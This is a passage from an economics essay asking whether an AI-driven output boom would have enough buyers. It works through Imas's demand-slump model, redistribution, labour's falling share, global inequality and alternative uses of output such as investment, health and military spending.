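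For example, suppose researchers want to find the lowest dose of a drug that works, out of 1,024 possible doses, and each test takes a year. If they test the middle dose, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on, they need ten tests and ten years. If they test every dose at once, they need about a thousand tests but only one year. Besiroglu imagined a world with a thousand times as much research effort, about the increase this example requires.

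But running more tests in parallel does not shorten each one. If doctors need to know whether a treatment is still safe after five years, following a thousand times as many patients will not give them the answer in two days. Simulations might, if they were reliable enough for doctors and regulators to trust. Researchers would first have to check them against results from real patients, including some in long trials that began before the boom.

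Clancy considered Besiroglu's answers speculative. AI has become much more capable since their 2023 debate, but faster thinking alone does not overcome the delays Clancy described. He expected governments to update their rules eventually, though democratic politics is slow. Besiroglu thought the enormous profits at stake would create strong pressure to remove or avoid the rules.

Digital goods face the fewest of these delays. Developers can test a new game or teaching program on millions of people in a week and change it the next day. But most digital goods compete for the same leisure hours, and copies cost almost nothing to make, so they may absorb little output even when people value them highly. Computing that runs without its owner's attention may absorb more, because it doesn't compete for those hours.

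Physical goods could absorb far more output, but they must first be built. A new type of vehicle needs factories and suppliers, and perhaps new roads or landing sites that require their own permits. AI could shorten the design work to days, but construction could still take years, at least until robots can build much faster than people. Producers could save time by working on several stages at once, but they would risk building factories for a design that fails its tests.

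New medical treatments suit a richer population particularly well, because people who already own plenty of things still want to be healthy, and most treatments take little leisure time. But they may also take the longest to prove safe. If researchers discovered a treatment in the third year of Patel's decade and tested it for five years, patients couldn't buy it until the eighth, when output would already be 40 times today's.

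## Who would buy the output, and what else could absorb it?

Patients still have to be able to pay for a new treatment after it passes its trials. Most people pay for things out of wages, and in the boom Patel described, machines would do the work that now earns those wages. Imas's island parable ended with machines idle for lack of paying customers. Imas also built a numerical model, which makes it easier to see what would have to go wrong for output to fall.

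### Imas's model, step by step

Imas divides the population into workers, who earn wages, and owners, who earn returns on machines, land and energy. The two groups differ in their marginal propensity to consume, the fraction of an extra dollar of income that a household spends. Workers spend 90 cents and owners spend 20. Labour's share, the fraction of all income that goes to workers, starts at 60%. When total income rises by a dollar, spending therefore rises by

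0.60 × $0.90 + 0.40 × $0.20 = $0.62

Households also buy a certain amount whatever their income. This baseline consumption depends only on prices and starts at 38. Firms make only what they can sell, and every purchase becomes someone's income, 62% of which is spent again. The first 38 of spending leads to another 23.6, then another 14.6, and so on. The total is

output = baseline consumption ÷ (1 − fraction of extra income spent) = 38 ÷ 0.38 = 100

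Then AI takes over most work. Labour's share of income falls to 5% and prices fall by 30%. Baseline consumption rises only to 40, because households already have nearly all they want. Owners now receive 95% of income, so an extra dollar of income raises spending by only 23.5 cents. Output falls to 40 ÷ 0.765, or about 52. This is little more than half its previous level, even though firms could produce far more.

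The table applies the same formula to some other cases.

| Case | Workers' share of income, including transfers | Baseline consumption | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60% | 38 | 100 |
| Imas's example | 5% | 40 | 52 |
| Baseline consumption doubles | 5% | 76.5 | 100 |
| Transfers restore workers' share | 60% | 40 | 105 |
| Hundredfold increase with transfers | 60% | 3,800 | 10,000 |
| Hundredfold increase without transfers | 5% | 7,650 | 10,000 |

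If cheaper and newer goods doubled baseline consumption, output would not fall, even though workers had lost almost all their income. Transfers from owners to workers would also prevent the fall, but would raise output only to 105. For output to rise a hundredfold, baseline consumption would have to rise 100-fold with transfers and about 200-fold without them. Imas designed the model to study slumps, so the last two rows are only a rough guide, but they suggest that sharing the income matters much less for a hundredfold increase than having enough things worth buying.

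The fall also depends on what happens to savings. Owners save 80 cents of each extra dollar, and in the basic model nobody borrows this money to build a house or a factory. Normally, interest rates would fall until somebody borrowed it.

Imas thinks advanced AI will "probably not" shrink the economy. He expects automation to be gradual, people to find new things to want, and governments to step in before output falls. When he and Trammell discussed the essay with Patel in June 2026, Imas recalled that Trammell had called it "pretty dumb" because the conditions were so implausible, and that he had replied that this was the point. He still thinks weak demand could push growth towards the lower end of current forecasts.

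### When savings cannot become investment

Imas extends the model by adding investment, so that an output of 100 consists of 85 units of consumption and 15 of investment. After labour's share collapses, households would consume less than 50 units, so investment would have to exceed 50 to keep output at 100. Firms would want to invest that much only if borrowing became extremely cheap. But interest rates can't fall far below zero, because savers can hold cash instead.

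Firms that expect few customers then cut investment, which lowers incomes and sales further. Output settles at 23 ÷ (1 − 0.235 − 0.15), or about 37, where 23 is the baseline consumption that fits the starting point and 0.15 is the fraction of output that firms invest.

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) presents a fuller model in which owners always want more goods but also like holding wealth for its own sake. As they get richer, they save more of each extra dollar. In the model, automation causes a slump with high unemployment if policymakers do nothing. So a slump can happen even when owners still want more goods, as long as they prefer saving to spending and something stops their savings from becoming investment.

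If the central bank instead keeps everyone employed, the same automation causes a boom. Firms invest more at first, and workers later consume more than before, because output grows by more than their share of it falls. The central bank may have to accept some inflation early on, and interest rates may reach zero later. Fornaro and Wolf therefore recommend subsidising employment as well. Subsidies would work only if employers still had a use for workers, which they might not in the economy Patel described.

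### Does the income have to go somewhere?

In a popular version of the collapse story, Citrini Research's *2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, AI replaces office workers and destroys consumer demand. Citrini argued that nothing would naturally stop this spiral because AI systems do not buy goods, according to Built In's *Will Agentic AI Actually Crash the Global Economy in 2 Years?*

Cowen rejected the idea in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026). He argued that if AI's owners are earning billions, people must be buying their products at prices those buyers can afford. Falling prices would also let people buy more with the money they already have, he added, and exciting new goods would tempt them to spend it. *Citrini's Scenario Is a Great but Deeply Flawed Thought* adds that in the scenario, output per hour booms while wages collapse, so the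 country gets richer even as its workers lose out.

Whatever an economy sells becomes somebody's income. This holds even in Imas's slump, where output and income are both 52, because idle machines add to neither. Cowen's argument therefore also requires prices and investment to adjust until the machines are in use. That is likely if people want new goods or see profitable things to build, but it doesn't follow from output equaling income.

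Marginal Revolution's *More on the economics of AGI* (2026) quotes the financial firm Citadel's list of conditions for a lasting slump. AI would have to spread much faster and replace nearly all labour, computing would have to expand without limit, governments would have to do nothing, and investment would have to absorb almost none of the savings. The last condition is hard to reconcile with unlimited growth in computing, because building computers requires investment.

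Optimistic models can also build their conclusions into their assumptions. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) acknowledges that it sets saving equal to investment and keeps output at its potential, so lost jobs cannot cause a slump. Such a model can estimate who would own the machines, but it cannot test whether there would be enough demand to keep them running.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why firms might automate too much even if they all foresaw the loss of customers. Suppose a firm saves $70 by replacing a $100 worker with a $30 AI, and the worker then spends $35 less on the industry's products. In an industry of ten firms, the firm that automates loses only $3.50 of those sales, and the other nine lose the rest. With many firms, each automates about twice as much as would be best for them jointly. A basic income would help the workers,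 but it would not change this incentive.

In the basic version of this model, however, the firms produce as much as before and the price falls until customers buy it all. Workers lose wages and firms lose profits. The model is a good argument about how fast firms should automate, but it gives little reason to think the output would go unsold.

### When people save too little

Falling wages could also shrink an economy by reducing saving. In *Robots Are Us*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues model an economy in which people work when young and live on their savings when old. Those savings pay for the economy's machines. The economy produces "corn", meaning goods that machines and software can make, and "prayers", meaning personal services.

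Technology improves in this model when software lasts longer. At first programmers earn more, because their code stays useful, and their extra saving pays for more machines. But old code accumulates until firms need few new programmers. Programmers then move into personal services, which pushes down wages there too. Young people save less, so the economy has fewer machines, and wages fall again.

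In one simulation that Imas describes, national income first rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below where it started. Wages end up 25% lower and the stock of machines 65% lower. When people in the model save much more of their wages, the same technology makes them permanently better off.

This mechanism is unlikely to matter for Patel's question, because each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years and the decline would come long after the decade he asks about. The result also depends on the size of the technological improvement. *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) finds that in some cases small improvements in robots make later generations worse off while large ones make them better off. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) reaches a similar result for junior jobs, which give people the experience they need for senior ones. Automating those jobs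 lowers long-run output when the cost savings are small, but a hundredfold boom would require very large savings.

The results also depend on who saves. *Automation, stagnation, and the implications of a robot tax* (2022) warns that the way economists model saving changes the predicted effect of automation. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that a saving rate of about 20% would be enough for explosive growth if an AI worker cost $15,000. They note that AI might raise saving by concentrating wealth among people who save a lot. In their model, those people's savings would pay for new machines, whereas in Imas's model, high saving by owners causes a slump.

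A government would prevent Imas's slump by giving income to people who spend it, and the decline in *Robots Are Us* by giving income to people who save it. Imas suggests that a public investment fund could do both by giving everyone a stake in the machines and paying them dividends.

### How far has labour's share fallen?

American workers received 52.7% of the output of nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). This was the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The share was 66.2% in late 1960 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). The Federal Reserve's Barr said it stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026).

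A different measure is pay and benefits as a share of all the income the country earns. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half of that income.

These shares are still about ten times the 5% in Imas's example, and most of the decline came before AI could do much work. Imas told Patel that he saw no real evidence of mass job losses from AI. He also mentioned research that finds no long-run decline when the accounting rules are kept the same.

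The American record gives a rough test of Imas's model. If baseline consumption had stayed at 38, the model implies that the fall in labour's share from 60% to 52.7% would have reduced output by 12%. Instead, American output has grown by more than half since 2001. Households found more things to buy, and many borrowed to pay for them. But labour's share fell only a little over those 25 years, so this is weak evidence about what would happen if it collapsed within ten.

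Labour's share could fall much further if AI became able to do everything. Restrepo (2025) concludes that it would approach zero as computing power expanded, because growth would come from computers. Most people would then depend on property or the government for income.

### Would governments share the income?

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that full automation could push wages below what people need to survive, but they expect most people to become much richer through investments, rents and government payments. As evidence, they cite the rise in public social spending in developed countries from less than 10% of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35% today.

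The essay compares the future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce but most welfare benefits go only to citizens. Citizens have a minimum pension of over $5,700 a month and can retire at 50. After automation, the essay argues, all of humanity could be like Qatari citizens, with AI systems in place of the migrants. If American output and tax revenue rose tenfold, the government could afford to lower the retirement age to 18 and pay each adult over $150,000 a year, which would take roughly 13% of the enlarged output.

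Whether a government would choose to redistribute is less certain. Barnett and colleagues argue that if the rich could block redistribution, progressive taxes and large welfare programmes would not exist. Pensions support their case particularly well, because they go mostly to people whose work employers no longer need. But welfare states developed while governments needed workers to pay taxes and fight wars, and while workers could strike. No country has tested whether redistribution would survive without that bargaining power.

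Qatar is also a doubtful model for sharing the income of private companies. Its government owns the gas fields, so it gets the income from them without having to tax anyone. Imas worries that people who live on government payments would be vulnerable to whoever is in power. He prefers to give them property rights in capital, which they could not sell.

Such a fund would have to choose its investments and might miss the companies that earn the most. It would also take time to pay out much. Imas told Patel that a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes, could help from the day it became law. Trammell suggested that a government could raise money with a broad tax, such as one on consumption, then buy shares and hand them out.

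A fast boom might make governments more likely to respond. Imas said that a quick rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points would become a national emergency, and governments acted quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic. Gradual job losses are easier to ignore. American telephone operators lost their jobs to machines over about 20 years, and many ended up in worse-paid work.

If governments paid out 15% to 35% of output in equal amounts after a hundredfold increase, each person would receive 15 to 35 times today's average income. This would prevent mass poverty and the kind of slump Imas describes. But most of the new income would still go to owners, who would have to find a use for it.

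### Would the money cross borders?

Unmet wants are largest in poor countries, where many people lack goods that rich countries have had for a century. *Life after work* is much less reassuring about these people. It says the risk of destitution is small "at least for citizens of high-income democracies", and the social spending it cites goes almost entirely to each country's own residents. Rich countries give well under 1% of their national income in foreign aid. Qatar's example is also discouraging, because migrants do most of the work there but do not share in most of the benefits.

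Who buys the output affects how much the world can consume in total, as well as how fair the outcome is. About a sixth of the world's people live in high-income countries. If they had to absorb the whole increase, each would need to consume about 600 times what the average person in the world consumes now.

People in poor countries might benefit without any aid if machines made goods extremely cheap, but they would still need something to sell. Imas told Patel that automation could let rich countries make for themselves what they now import, so poorer countries would lose their customers. In a better scenario, freely available AI models would stay only six to nine months behind the best ones, and every country could use them.

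Trammell recommends that poor countries invest in the AI economy now, through sovereign wealth funds or subsidies for their citizens' savings. Trammell thinks this is still feasible, since private companies make up well under 20% of the value of all but the smallest American firms. If an investment grew as fast as the economy in Patel's question, $1,000 would become about $100,000 in ten years. But a family with no savings would gain nothing from high returns, and a government with heavy debts may have little to invest. I therefore think the extra output would make it possible for the poor to catch up, but that this would not happen by itself.

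### What else could use the output?

Output that households don't consume could go to other uses. The table lists the main ones.

| Use | Does demand satiate? | Does it count in GDP? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines and data centres | Not for owners who want wealth for its own sake | Yes, as investment |
| Research | Slowly, while it keeps leading to new goods | Yes, mostly as investment |
| Health and longer life | Probably not, while treatments keep working | Treatments count, but extra years of life do not |
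| Military competition | Perhaps not, while rivals keep spending | Yes, as government spending |
| Philanthropy | Not for some donors | The goods it pays for count, but the gift does not |
| AI systems as buyers | Depends on what they want | Their own consumption counts only if statisticians treat them as consumers |

Research can raise the utility ceiling, and in the Forethought formula it takes a growing share of resources if ideas get harder to find. It could therefore use much of the output while people waited for new goods. But most research is worth paying for only if somebody eventually wants the results.

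Health may be the best long-term use of the extra output. As extra goods become less useful, people will pay more for another year of life. Vollrath doubted that a family could use many robot servants, but he accepted that people might keep building robots to do medical research. He suggested that comfortable people might want health even more, since they would have more to enjoy.

However, clinical trials would delay many new treatments beyond Patel's decade, and longer lives would not add many consumers in that time. About 60 million people die each year, so even if nobody died for ten years, the world's population would be only about 7% larger than it would otherwise have been.

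Military spending is different because its value depends on what rivals have. If two countries both double their forces, neither gains an advantage, and each has as much reason as before to want 10% more. The Forethought essay shows that in this central case, military spending keeps a constant share of the economy. At its current share of about 2.5% of world output, it would absorb only about 2.5% of the increase.

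The military's share of output could rise if the side with the larger force were almost certain to win. During the Second World War, the United States devoted more than a third of its output to the military. An arms race could therefore use up an enormous amount of output, all of it counted in GDP, while leaving everyone less safe. Advertising, lawsuits and cybersecurity can involve similar contests, though extra spending on a lawsuit may stop helping once both sides have made their best arguments.

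Philanthropy could pay for the catching up that governments neglect. Giving $1,000 to a poor family adds nothing to GDP by itself, but the food or medicine the family buys with it does. This kind of giving would shrink as poverty disappeared. But some donors think that creating more happy lives makes the world better. If AI systems could be happy, such a donor might want to create as many as possible, and the Forethought essay points out that no number would satisfy that wish. This source of demand depends on whether machines can have experiences at all, which is unresolved.

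AI systems might also buy things for themselves. The electricity that a company's AI uses is now a cost of production, like a bakery's flour. Trammell and Patel discussed a self-copying space probe that owned itself and spent its income on making more probes. Trammell pointed out that GDP includes only final consumption and investment, so the probe's effect on GDP would depend on whether statisticians recognised the probe as a person. Patel thought that competition might favour AI systems or firms that always try to grow. Such systems or firms could use any amount of output, but people would not be consuming it.

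### Can investment last without consumers?

Investment could absorb the most output soonest. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned a combined capital spend of up to about $740 billion that year, which is only about 0.6% of world output. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes a model in which the best level of AI investment for 2025 would have been $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The figure fell to about 15% when the model allowed for uncertain returns and for AI developers capturing only part of the benefits.

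Potlogea and Ho cannot fully explain why actual investment is so much lower, and they warn against taking the model's numbers literally. The reason for investing matters more here than the amount. Automation could eventually do work for which people now earn about $50 trillion a year, and in the model, investing so much is worthwhile because consumption then rises hugely. If nobody wanted the extra consumption, there would be no case for the investment.

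A data centre counts toward GDP when a company builds it, even if nobody uses it. But investors usually expect to sell something. A factory that makes robots can sell them to other robot factories for a while, but if the final factory has no customers, none of the earlier investments will earn a return.

The problem would show up in prices. In an extreme case that Trammell described to Patel, every robot can turn into 100 robots within a year, while the number of ballerinas stays the same. If each robot then trades for a hundredth as many ballet tickets as before, an owner with 100 times as many robots can see no more ballet, so the return on investment is zero when measured in ballet tickets, even though it looks enormous when measured in robots.

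Some people may want to own more machines rather than consume more. Patel noted that Mark Zuckerberg could spend more of Meta's profits on himself but prefers to have the company build data centres. Trammell added that people who never tire of accumulating will save the most and could eventually own most of the wealth. Just two people competing to be the richest could, in principle, keep demand for machines growing.

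Imas doubted that many people are like this. He said that rich industrialists have usually wanted admiration, and spent their fortunes on things that would bring it, such as libraries. Trammell replied that some have wanted to accumulate without limit, but after they died their heirs or foundations spent the money. With longer lives, such people could keep accumulating. Investment could then continue without consumers, because the owners would value owning the machines for its own sake.

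Over ten years, investment can grow much faster than consumption without such unusual owners, as long as investors expect customers later. If investment rose from a quarter of output to three-quarters during a hundredfold boom, consumption would have to rise only 33-fold. An investment share that high would be unprecedented, since even China invested less than half of its output at the height of its boom. And if investment then returned to a quarter of output, households would have to triple their consumption from that higher level to keep the new machines in use.
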